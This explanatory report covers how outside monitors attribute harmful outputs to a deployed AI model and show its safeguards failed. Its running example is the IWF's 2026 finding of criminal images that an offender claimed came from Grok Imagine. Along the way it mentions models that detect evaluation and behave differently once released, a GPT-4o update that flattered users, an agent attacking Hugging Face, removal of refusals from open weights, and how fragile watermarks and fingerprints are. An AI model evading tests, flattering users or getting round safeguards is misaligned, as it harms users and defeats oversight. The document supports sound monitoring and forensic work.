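# How outside monitors show that a released AI model's safeguards have failed

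## What an outside monitor has to show

Field monitoring is the search for harmful outputs of an AI model after its release by people other than its provider, the company that runs the model as a service or publishes it for others to run. These monitors include hotlines, researchers, journalists and people who go to court. They start with an output, such as a picture on a forum or a conversation saved on a phone. They must then show which model produced it and that one of the model's safeguards failed. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model or service from producing a given harmful output, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out finished pictures, or limiting who may use the service.

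In tests before release, the tester chooses the request, knows the version of the model and keeps the answer. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, points out that a controlled setting cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently when given the same input twice. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently once released.

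The provider also monitors the model after release, and is better placed to do so than outsiders. In the usual arrangement, described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), fast automatic classifiers screen requests and answers as they pass, slower ones recheck whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews search the stored logs for what both missed. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. That figure covers service faults in general, so it is only a rough guide to harmful outputs, but it suggests that a provider's monitors don't catch everything.

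The evidence an outside monitor can see depends a lot on what kind of monitor it is. A hotline receives public reports of illegal content, assesses it and has it removed. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, handles child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or generated. It is one of only a few bodies in the world licensed to search for such material actively, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. Analysts can see the file and the page it appeared on, but usually not the request or the model that produced it.

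When a service publishes a model's outputs, researchers can collect thousands of them, as AI Forensics did in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) with pictures that the chatbot Grok posted on the social network X. This produces counts, but only of public outputs. Journalists get evidence from sources and from users who show them their screens. Their stories also feed the public incident databases, and one participant in the workshops behind the NIST study complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A litigant may have the whole conversation on the device where it took place, and can ask a court to order the provider to produce its own records. Apart from regulators, no one else outside the company can compel the provider to do so.

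Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by what they can access and use an invented incident to show how much their findings depend on it. An AI assistant at a financial firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which has the model and its training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and stored documents but not the model. It can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and it reaches medium confidence. The regulator has only the assistant's outputs, which is roughly the position of most field monitors. It can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but it cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or in its inputs, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

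### Five premises

The step from "this output exists" to "a safeguard of model M failed" rests on five premises:

1. Output: the thing found is real evidence, and of a harmful kind.
2. Model: M made it.
3. Route: it came through the provider's own service, and not from a derivative model, which is a model that somebody made by training a released one further.
4. Safeguard: a safeguard then in force was meant to stop it.
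5. Scale: such outputs are frequent enough, or this one severe enough, to count as a failure and not a stray error.

An invented case shows how each of the five can be false while the other four are true. A company offers an image generator, Heron, on its website. It has also published Heron's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This makes Heron an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run or alter without the company's filters. A hosted model, by contrast, can be used only through the provider's servers, where filters and logs apply. On the company's website, a filter is supposed to block every nude picture of a real person. A researcher finds a nude picture of a town councillor on a forum, under the words "made with Heron".

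Perhaps the councillor ordered the picture herself, for a charity calendar. Heron made it on the website, the filter that should have blocked it didn't, and the same thing happens daily. The filter is failing, but this output harmed nobody, so the output premise is false. In a messier and probably more common case, the model premise is false too, because the picture is an ordinary photograph or somebody forged the screenshot. Even specialists find it hard to tell photographs from generated images. IWF analysts often recognise synthetic material only because they know the victims. Some offenders exploit this difficulty by claiming that genuine recordings of abuse are AI-made, a tactic called the deepfake defence.

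The company's software may also have passed the request to a different model without telling the user, perhaps because the website was busy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this kind of substitution, which providers may use to cut costs or balance load, and which users cannot easily detect. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints, each an address offering one named model, at three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a check of the model's fingerprint, a statistical pattern that appears in a model's outputs without anyone designing it. Harmfulness scores ranged from somewhat below the official service's score to nearly twice as high. A researcher who tests a model through a reseller may therefore blame a company for another model's failure, or miss a failure in the company's own model.

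Someone may instead have downloaded Heron and made the picture at home. In that case, the model is Heron and the website's filter was in force, but the request never passed through it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the route premise is so fragile for open weights. A user can easily switch off a filter that sits outside the model, and further training can remove the refusals the model learned. People have already made thousands of text models with the aim of removing refusals.

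A picture doesn't show that a company's filter failed if the company switched the filter on after the picture was made. Outsiders often cannot check whether a safeguard was in place at the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. A monitor may have to infer a safeguard from the terms of use, which prohibit certain uses but don't prove that anything prevents them.

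Finally, even if the other four premises hold, the picture may be a fluke. Suppose users ask Heron for forbidden pictures 100,000 times a day and the filter stops 99.99 percent of them. Ten still get out each day, so finding one on a forum is consistent with a very good filter. The researcher can try to get such pictures herself, but if 300 attempts produce nothing, she can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 percent (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). At a 1 percent success rate, users would still get a thousand forbidden pictures a day.

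A single success by an expert also doesn't show that a model's safeguards are worse than those of other models. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. One failure can be enough if it is severe, as most people would say of a single CSAM image. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

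The doubts also compound. If a monitor is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, it is about 59 percent sure of the conclusion (0.9^5).

### Absent, ineffective and removed safeguards

"The safeguard failed" can describe three situations. An absent safeguard is one the provider chose not to install. An ineffective safeguard was in place but did not work. A removed safeguard was part of an open-weight model until somebody altered the weights to get rid of it. Only an ineffective safeguard satisfies all five premises, because an absent one contradicts the safeguard premise and a removed one contradicts the route premise. The provider may still be at fault in those two cases, but the complaint is then about its decision to leave the safeguard out or to publish the weights, and the evidence has to bear on that decision.

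A typical sign of an absent safeguard is that plain requests succeed, as AI Forensics reported of Grok. A very poor filter would look much the same, so the sign is not conclusive without some record of what the provider had installed. If the service is working as designed, sending the provider a bug report achieves little, because the design itself has to change. If the provider will not change it, it is left to customers, legislators and regulators to press for the change.

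Ineffective safeguards need a technical fix, which can be quick on a hosted model. The provider can fix the specific flaw, or add layers so that one failure no longer lets a harmful output through, for instance by combining a model trained to refuse with filters on requests and answers. It can also return to an earlier version. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI did this in April 2025 after outside evaluation found that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

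Developers cannot retreat in this way once people have downloaded a model's weights. The same paper's contrasting example is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. Remedies have to target the people who alter and pass on models, the sites that host them, and the next release, from which a developer can try to leave out dangerous training data so that removing the safeguards unlocks less. The UK has targeted the people who alter models. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (2026), a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised for CSAM carries up to five years in prison but does not criminalise AI developers. Enforcing such rules depends on knowing where an altered model came from, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes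 tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among its priorities.

If the diagnosis is wrong, the repair won't fix the fault. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives an example involving AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf and keep a memory between tasks. Operators may retrain the model when the fault lay in corrupted memory. Heron's owners would make a similar mistake if they tightened the website's filter in response to a picture made on somebody's home computer.

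### Grades of attribution

Attribution is the finding that an output came from a particular model and, where possible, from a particular version and service. It establishes the model premise and, at best, the route premise as well. It has five grades.

| Grade | What supports it | In the Heron case |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by users | Somebody names the model | The caption on the forum |
| Consistent with the evidence | Other facts fit the claim, without excluding rival models | The picture has Heron's usual dimensions and appeared after its launch |
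| Replicated | Someone obtains the same kind of output from the service under recorded conditions | The researcher logs her requests and gets nude pictures of a consenting volunteer |
| Confirmed by the provider | The provider acknowledges the output as its model's | The company finds the request in its logs |
| Established by a regulator or court | An official body makes a finding on the evidence | A regulator names Heron in a decision |

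An outside monitor who has only the output can seldom show more than that it is consistent with a particular model. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) proves that two language models whose output distributions overlap everywhere are in principle indistinguishable by their text. Usage logs can reduce the number of candidate models. A watermark, a signal the provider embeds so that others can recognise the output later, may also help if it is present and has survived.

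Replication is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the service can produce such an output now, not that it produced this one in March. Providers update models without notice, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that investigators lack "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version and settings that produced it.

The IWF (2025) explained that testing for CSAM also carried a legal risk, because anyone who tested whether a product would generate this material could commit an offence if it did. A hotline therefore could not simply prompt a model to find out. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, lets ministers permit chosen organisations to carry out such tests.

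The chain of evidence is the set of documented links from an output in the world back to the model, the account and the person behind it. A provider can supply the missing part of this chain, and sometimes only the provider can. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that when an autonomous agent attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the attack was attributed only once the site's investigation connected with OpenAI's own. But providers have a stake in the finding, so an admission against a company's interest deserves a good deal of trust. A bare denial deserves much less, particularly when somebody has already replicated the output.

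These grades measure how firmly an output is tied to a model, not how reliable the publication is. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) sorts evidence about AI incidents by origin: primary material from the parties, regulators or standards bodies at the top, reputable reporting that attributes its claims in the middle, and unverified material at the bottom. A careful newspaper story would fall in the middle level, but if its only evidence of which model was used is users' word, the attribution is still only "claimed by users".

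The two highest grades usually take the longest to reach. The confirmation lag is the time between a harmful output and its confirmation by the provider, a regulator or a court. By the time it ends, the model version that produced the output may no longer be available, and whoever confirms the output then has to rely on what the first person to find it saved.

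## The Internet Watch Foundation's finding on Grok, January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) announced that its analysts had found illegal pictures of girls on a dark web forum, a site reachable only through software that hides users' identity and location. Users of the forum said they had made such pictures with Grok Imagine, the image and video generator of Elon Musk's company xAI. The analysts could judge the pictures with authority but, in large part because of how the IWF works, they had little more than the users' word that Grok had made them.

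### How the hotline works

Creating, possessing or sharing CSAM is a crime in Britain, so most people who come across it can only report it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has legal permission to view, assess and keep it, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). While searching for CSAM, IWF analysts also read what offenders write to each other. Children in the UK can report sexual pictures of themselves through a separate service, Report Remove. The UK government says the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports as containing or linking to CSAM in 2025.

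An analyst assessing a report has to decide whether the picture is illegal and how serious it is. UK law sorts indecent photographs of children into three categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers all other indecent images. The same categories apply to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, whatever produced them. A different law covers cartoons and other images that don't look like photographs. An analyst can therefore grade a realistic picture without knowing whether it came from a camera or a model.

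The IWF then works to have the picture removed. It adds the page's address to one list and the picture's hash to another. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a website recognise a copy without anyone having to look at the picture again. In March 2026 the IWF said its hash list had more than three million entries. The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes new rules from the British regulator that extend this matching to more sites, including pornography services.

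The procedure exists to get pictures taken down, and no step requires finding out which model made them. A hash identifies a file but carries no information about its origin. Any evidence about a particular model is mostly a by-product.

### What Alexander confirmed

According to NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), the IWF said the forum's users were sharing "criminal imagery" that they credited to Grok, including topless pictures of girls. NBC noted that these seemed more extreme than the Grok pictures of children in revealing clothing that people had recently reported. A day later, the Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) gave the girls' ages as 11 to 13 and quoted Ngaire Alexander, head of the IWF's hotline, who confirmed that analysts had discovered criminal imagery of children "which appears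 to have been created using the tool".

Alexander confirmed that the analysts had found the pictures and that they were criminal, but she said only that Grok "appears" to have been used to make them. The Guardian's headline left out this uncertainty, so anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the IWF had traced the pictures to xAI. The article's first sentence did say that criminals were "claiming" to have used Grok. NBC's headline attributed the claim to the users.

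The IWF gave more detail in *Harm without limits*, published on 24 March. In January, its analysts had seen one offender share 16 images and say they came from Grok Imagine. Three met the threshold for Category C. The analysts would consider eight of the other 13 "exploitative", a label for pictures that are troubling but evidently not criminal. These are presumably the images Alexander was describing, although the January coverage refers to users in the plural. The IWF now called the offender's claim about Grok "unverifiable".

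The finding that three images were criminal is about as firm as a finding can be without a court ruling. It depends on what the images show, which trained analysts assess every day, and it holds regardless of who or what made them. Analysts have to estimate the age of a child who may not exist, and Category C is closest to the legal borderline. But the law protects everyone under 18, so an analyst who judges a girl to be 13 would have to be wrong by five years for the image to show an adult.

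The finding that Grok made the images belongs in the lowest grade of attribution, "claimed by users", though there are two arguments for a higher grade. Grok was posting sexualised pictures on X in the same weeks, some of them of children, so the claim was plausible. Also, people don't usually admit without a reason to making CSAM on a company's servers, since the company might be able to trace it.

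I don't think the poster's admission or the pictures that Grok posted on X give the IWF's finding much support. The poster was anonymous, so he risked little by the admission, and offenders on these forums have a reason to boast because they win admiration for the pictures they make. He may also have been honest but wrong, for instance if he was on another website that traded on Grok's name. The pictures on X show what Grok would do in public there, but they don't connect it to these 16 files. The IWF may have based "appears" on technical evidence that it didn't publish in January, but then it would hardly have written "unverifiable" in March.

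If the poster was telling the truth, the model premise would hold. Because Grok Imagine runs on xAI's servers, the route premise would hold too, unless somebody altered the pictures afterwards. Three images of this kind are also severe enough to count without any estimate of how common they are. The safeguard premise would still be open. Nobody outside xAI knows what the poster asked for, how many attempts he made, or which filters were running that day, so outsiders could not tell whether a safeguard was absent or ineffective. Someone with access to xAI's logs could find out most of this. The IWF cannot demand them, though Ofcom, which went on to investigate X, has powers to require information. Eleven weeks after the announcement, the IWF could still say no more about where the pictures came from.

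### Evidence of origin

An image's metadata, the information stored with it in the file, is sometimes better evidence than its caption. It can record the model and software that produced the image, along with any LoRAs, which are small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular subject. But the Internet Watch Foundation warns that people can often remove the metadata entirely. Anyone able to do that could presumably also insert a false name. LoRAs are mostly add-ons for models that people run themselves, so metadata is likely to reveal more about open-weight models than about a hosted one like Grok Imagine.

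An overly polished finish used to help analysts recognise generated images, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped being a reliable sign in 2025. Many generated images are still glossy, but others are grainy and badly lit, like the ordinary photographs analysts see every day. Often analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim, which is possible only for children whose images have circulated before. Recognising the victim also doesn't show which model produced the image.

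IWF analysts record a picture as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates that it is. Sometimes the only indication is the poster's own claim. In the Grok case, nothing the IWF has published rules out that the offender's post was the only reason to think the 16 images were synthetic. If he lied about that too, the girls in the images would be real, but the images would still be criminal because the law treats real and AI-generated images alike.

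The IWF had a similar difficulty with a chatbot website in 2025. Over two months, its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM there, some of it behind the chat window and some in the chatbots' galleries. The IWF could not confirm that the chatbots had generated the images, because testing them was outside its legal remit and an operator can put images from anywhere on a website.

A hotline usually has only the picture to work from, but police who have a suspect can connect the picture to the person and the software. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson of generating indecent images of children, and the detective who led the case could name the commercial program Nelson had used to transform photographs of real children.

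The IWF also blacks out the generator's name when it quotes offenders who praise one. It presumably does this to avoid recommending the tool to other offenders, which is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot use the published quotations to count which models offenders mention. Grok is an exception, which the IWF names in full in a document that omits the names of most tools offenders praise.

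### What hotline counts measure

In 2025 the IWF recorded 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse and found that 4,586 of them, about 1 percent, were AI-generated. It also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024, bringing the year's total of AI-generated images and videos to 8,029. Of the AI-generated videos, 65 percent were in Category A, compared with 43 percent of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated.

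Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the count for the first half of 2026 was 6,310 images, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. Pandey gives the 2025 figure as 4,512, which is 74 lower than the figure in the IWF's annual data, and does not explain the difference. Using the IWF's figure, the increase is 38 percent. With either figure, the monthly rate nearly tripled. The new count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), so it is not comparable with the 8,029. In the same six months, Report Remove received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked or altered pictures of them to look explicit, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

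These counts include only what analysts could recognise, so the real numbers may be higher. The counts can still show that the problem is growing, at least when the growth is this large. None of them is broken down by model. Such a breakdown might seem useful because it would look like a ranking of models by the quality of their safeguards.

The Internet Watch Foundation reports that offenders prefer open-weight models, which they can use without a provider monitoring them. In December 2025, analysts counted 202 adapted models on offer on one forum. Offenders also advise each other against hosted services, including Grok Imagine, because a provider may keep records that lead to an arrest. Some forums ban members who try to use such services for CSAM. The 16 images supposedly made with Grok therefore came from a community that mostly avoided it.

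Suppose that a hotline did record a model for each picture. The number of pictures under a model's name would then be roughly

attempts × share that succeed × share that the hotline sees and can name.

Only the second factor measures how well the safeguards stop a request. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern the IWF describes.

| Model | Attempts | Share that succeed | Images made | Share seen and named | Expected count |
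|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, no safeguards left | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Hosted, weak filter | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Hosted, strong filter | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The open-weight model looks a thousand times worse by count than the hosted model with the weak filter, although an attempt is only twice as likely to succeed on it. The two hosted models differ fiftyfold in how often they let a request through, but the hotline would hardly see a difference in its counts. If pictures turn up independently, the count for the weak filter is zero more than a third of the time (e^-1 is about 0.37). In reality, offenders post in batches, as with the 16 images, so zeros would be even more common.

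The order can reverse. Suppose a rumour spreads that the service with the strong filter keeps no records, and attempts on it rise to 200,000. It then produces 2,000 images, and the expected count is four, which makes it look worse than the service whose filter stops only half of all requests.

Keeping logs seems to do some good by scaring offenders away. A provider could argue that this is a kind of protection and that a low count reflects it, which is fair if the question is how much abuse material the service adds to the world. But a low count shows almost nothing about whether the service would refuse someone who wasn't scared, such as a teenager with a classmate's photograph who has never heard of these forums and their advice.

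The table would attribute some failures of hosted models to a different model. IWF analysts saw forum users discuss getting technical help with open-weight generators from mainstream chatbots while hiding what the help was for. If a chatbot gave such help, its safeguards failed, but the table would list any resulting picture under the open-weight model.

Publicity creates a bias in the opposite direction. Grok's pictures on X were already news when the IWF made its announcement, so newspapers were much more likely to report a claim about Grok than one about an obscure generator. Because of this and the blacked-out names, public statements probably overrepresent Grok among the tools that offenders mention, even though the underlying counts underrepresent hosted models. It isn't obvious how anyone could correct for both biases at once.

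### Why outsiders could not test Grok

The IWF had no legal protection for testing Grok Imagine directly, which would have been the usual next step. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that when a minister introduced changes to the Bill in November 2025, peers heard that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing". Developers faced this risk even with their own models, and the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* states that they could not identify when safeguards failed or check that a repair had worked.

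The law thus prevents researchers from replicating findings about one of the worst kinds of output a model can produce. They can test related behavior, such as whether a service will undress a consenting adult in a photo. If it will, that is a bad sign, but it does not prove that the service would do the same with children, because the provider may well filter those requests more strictly.

The UK's answer is what the government calls the Technology Testing Defence, which works in two stages. First the Secretary of State makes regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers and attach conditions, without going back to Parliament for each one. An authorised tester who keeps to the rules has a defence against the offences that testing would otherwise involve. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation,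 charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

An earlier version of the bill allowed only investigations of generators of child abuse images. The final power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and it allows testers to establish whether a technology *may* be used to create such material. A general-purpose service like Grok Imagine would therefore be covered, even though nobody designed it for abuse. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and the IWF as possible testers, and in March 2026 the IWF said it was ready to test.

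If the IWF had held such an authorisation on 7 January, it could have tested Grok Imagine that day and recorded every request and result. If the tool had produced an illegal image, the IWF could have raised the attribution from "claimed by users" to "replicated". The image would also have shown that whatever safeguards xAI had were not stopping such requests at that moment. If plain requests had been enough to produce it, that would have suggested that a safeguard was absent. The 16 images would have remained unattributed, because the test could not show that the offender had done the same thing. A run of refusals would have proved little, for the same reason as with Heron's filter.

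The defence protects testers, but nothing in the memorandum requires a provider to open its model to them or to hand over logs that could connect a particular image to an account. The IWF has made a related complaint that tests are permitted but not required, and it wants assessment to be mandatory before a model goes on sale.

As of early December 2026, the government also does not appear to have made any regulations under the power or authorised any testers. The Act became law in April, but much of it takes effect in stages. In July, the law firm DWF warned in its guide *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* that the Act was not yet fully in force. In late August, the UK government's published text of the Act still marked the new offences on generators of child abuse images as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The testing defence may have a different starting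 date, but it cannot protect anyone until the government makes the regulations.

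## Can an image reveal which model made it?

A hotline that isn't allowed to test a generator and can't see the provider's logs has only the image to go on. The image can carry evidence of its origin as a record attached to the file, a signal the provider hid in the pixels, or a trace the generator accidentally left in them. Software appears to be much better than people at identifying the generator from the pixels. In *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2025), an experienced person tried to name the generator behind each of 650 images and got 242 right, or 37.23 percent, while a trained classifier got more than 90 percent.

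Most laboratory experiments use clean files from a known list of generators, but a picture from a forum has usually passed through several apps and may come from a generator that isn't on any list.

### Metadata and signed records

People can often strip ordinary metadata from a picture, as the IWF warns, and can presumably fake it too. A signed provenance record is metadata that nobody can alter unnoticed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a service generates a picture, it writes a statement of the picture's origin, adds a hash of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the pixels or the statement have changed. A valid signature from the provider is therefore almost as good evidence as the provider's own confirmation.

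A signed record helps only if the provider attaches one and every site that passes the picture on keeps it. Social platforms normally re-encode uploads, meaning they unpack the picture, often shrink it, and compress it again. This creates a new file without the record unless the platform deliberately carries it over. A missing record therefore doesn't show where a picture came from, since photographs, pictures from services that don't sign, and re-encoded pictures can all lack one.

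Lawmakers have started to require more cooperation. California's AI Transparency Act makes provenance a legal obligation and requires the providers it covers to offer public detection tools, according to *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, Meta committed to the EU's code of practice on the same subject.

### Watermarks

A watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. One method, Tree-Ring, puts a pattern into that noise, and a detector later looks for traces of the pattern in the finished picture. Another, Stable Signature, retrains the last part of the generator so that every picture it produces contains a watermark.

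A watermark can identify the model behind an image only if the provider embedded it, and outsiders usually need the provider's detector to read it. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* describes watermark evidence as explicit and relatively robust, but Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) note in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* that most images in circulation carry no watermark. People can also remove or forge watermarks, so neither the presence nor the absence of one is conclusive.

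### Fingerprints and the double reconstruction test

A fingerprint is a trace that a model leaves in its images without the provider having to add anything. It resembles the faint noise pattern that investigators can use to match a photograph to a particular camera. Much of the fingerprint comes from the steps that enlarge a small internal grid of numbers into a full picture. Synthetic speech has such traces too, and they helped identify the voice generator behind a fake phone call in 2024.

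Most current image generators contain an autoencoder, a pair of networks called an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a compact code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. The generator produces a new code and passes it to the decoder, so every picture from such a model comes out of that model's decoder. The method AEDR, short for "autoencoder double reconstruction", tests whether a picture came out of a particular model's decoder. *AEDR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method roughly as follows.

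1. Pass the picture x through the suspected model's encoder and decoder. This gives a slightly different picture, x\*. Call the average squared difference between the pixels of x\* and x the first loss, L₁.
2. Pass x\* through the same autoencoder. This gives x\*\*, and the difference between x\*\* and x\* is the second loss, L₂.
3. Divide the first loss by the second: t = L₁ / L₂.

If x came from this decoder, both passes change it by about the same small amount, so t is close to 1. If x came from anywhere else, the first pass makes it more like the pictures this decoder produces, which leaves less for the second pass to change, so t is well above 1. For example, invented losses of 0.00011 and 0.0001 give t = 1.1, which fits the suspected model, while losses of 0.0004 and 0.0001 give t = 4, which suggests a different source.

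Earlier methods used only one loss, which depends heavily on what the picture shows. A clear sky is easier to reconstruct than a hedge, whichever model made the picture. Newer autoencoders also reconstruct other models' pictures almost as well as their own. Dividing one loss by the other removes much of the effect of the picture's content. AEDR corrects for the rest by multiplying the ratio t by a measure of how uniform the picture is, which is 1 for a blank picture and lower for a busy one. To set the cutoff, the researchers computed the result for 500 pictures known to come from the suspected model and chose a value that most of them fell below.

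The test of AEDR used 9,000 images: 1,000 real ones from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and 1,000 from each of eight generators. Five of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion, and the others were FLUX.1-dev, Kandinsky 2.1 and VQ-Diffusion. Half of the images were used to set the cutoffs and the other half to test them. In trials with equal numbers of images from the suspected model and one other generator, AEDR was right 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent for the best earlier method and 50 percent for guessing.

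The test is much less reliable for some pairs of models than the average suggests. The test for Kandinsky 2.1 wrongly accepted 215 of 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (43 percent) as Kandinsky's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Kandinsky's autoencoder, which rounds its codes to a fixed set of values and so reconstructs even its own pictures inexactly. A monitor who knew only the average would trust a match to Kandinsky far too much.

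AEDR also requires access to the suspected model's autoencoder. Anyone can download the autoencoder of an open-weight model, but for a hosted model such as Grok Imagine, an outsider would need the provider to share it or run the test.

### What compression does to the test

The AEDR experiments used clean files. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, a later paper by the same team, tests the method on processed ones. The team took images from seven generators and applied one of twelve ordinary edits to each, such as compression, blurring or resizing, at various strengths. They also sent images through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook with the default settings and downloaded them again.

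The table gives hit rates, the share of the suspected model's pictures that a test recognises. In each case the false match rate, the share of other pictures that the test wrongly accepts, is at most 1 percent. SpCon, the team's new method, has three versions that differ in the sample pictures they need.

| Method | Clean files | After one edit | After a social platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEDR | 94.6% | 29.6% | 23.7% |
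| SpCon, samples from the suspected model only | 88.0% | 37.3% | 25.8% |
| SpCon, also samples from unrelated sources | 98.9% | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| SpCon, also samples from the actual rivals | 99.9% | 70.2% | 71.1% |

AEDR thus misses three quarters of the pictures that have been through a platform. It adds up all the changes in a picture before dividing, so compression can shift the ratio by altering the fine detail. SpCon sorts the changes into 16 bands, from coarse to fine, for each of the three colour channels, and computes 48 ratios instead of one. If compression weakens a band by the same factor in both passes, the factor cancels and that band's ratio stays the same.

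Even these figures are a bit generous, because the researchers picked the best cutoff for each kind of processing after seeing the results. Somebody who finds a picture on a forum doesn't know how it was processed, so they need one cutoff for everything. With a cutoff fixed in advance, AEDR recognised 16 percent of the platform images and the best version of SpCon recognised 66 percent, both with false match rates under 1 percent.

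Repeated edits make the source model harder to identify than a single edit does. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random picture from the suspected model scores higher than a random picture from elsewhere. A perfect test has an AUC of 100 percent and a coin toss 50 percent. The best version of SpCon had an AUC of 98 percent after one edit, 86 percent after two and 64 percent after three. A picture that somebody has cropped, sent to a friend and reposted could easily have been through three edits.

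### Retrieval from the lowest bits

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented a method called LIDA in *Attribution as Retrieval*, at the computer vision conference CVPR. (This is a different Wang from the one behind AEDR.) LIDA needs no access to any generator. The investigator keeps a small library of pictures from known generators, and the software searches it for the one whose fingerprint is most similar to that of the picture in question.

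LIDA gets the fingerprint by discarding nearly everything visible in the image. A computer stores the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight binary digits, or bits. The highest bits determine what people see, and the lowest three make almost no visible difference. LIDA keeps only those three. If they are all zero, it sets the colour value to 0, and otherwise it sets it to 255. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary and becomes 0, while 203 is 11001011 and becomes 255. The result is a field of specks in which the subject is hard to make out but traces of the generator are easier to detect.

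A neural network then learns to compare these fields. It trains first on ordinary photographs, then on one, five or ten pictures from each generator in the library. On GenImage, a collection with about 1.35 million generated images from eight generators, the top match came from the right source 40.4 percent of the time with one sample per generator and 54.0 percent with ten, compared with 11.1 percent for random guessing. On a second collection, WildFake, accuracy was 50.6 percent with one sample and 62.3 percent with ten, but the researchers had merged some generators that were hard to tell apart. DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney counted as a single source, so a correct match to that source would not tell a monitor which company's model made the image.

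The results also vary widely between generators. With ten samples from each, LIDA recognised 98.5 percent of the pictures from BigGAN, an older type of generator, and 13.1 percent of those from Wukong, a Chinese model related to Stable Diffusion.

Wang and colleagues report strong robustness to JPEG, the usual compressed format for pictures online. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting of up to 100 controls how much. The lowest setting they tested was 85, which is mild compression. Lower settings will probably cause more errors, because even a tiny change in a pixel value can rewrite its lowest bits. Going from 127 to 128, for example, turns all three from one to zero. LIDA also did much worse when Livne and colleagues tested it on larger collections of newer generators, getting 24.0 percent right among 25 generators and 17.7 percent among 27.

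### Checking a single suspect

A monitor often starts with a particular model in mind, as the IWF did with Grok, and only wants to know whether that model made the picture. *One for All*, a paper by Fei, Dai and colleagues for the AI conference AAAI, presents a tool for this that works on models that weren't in its training data.

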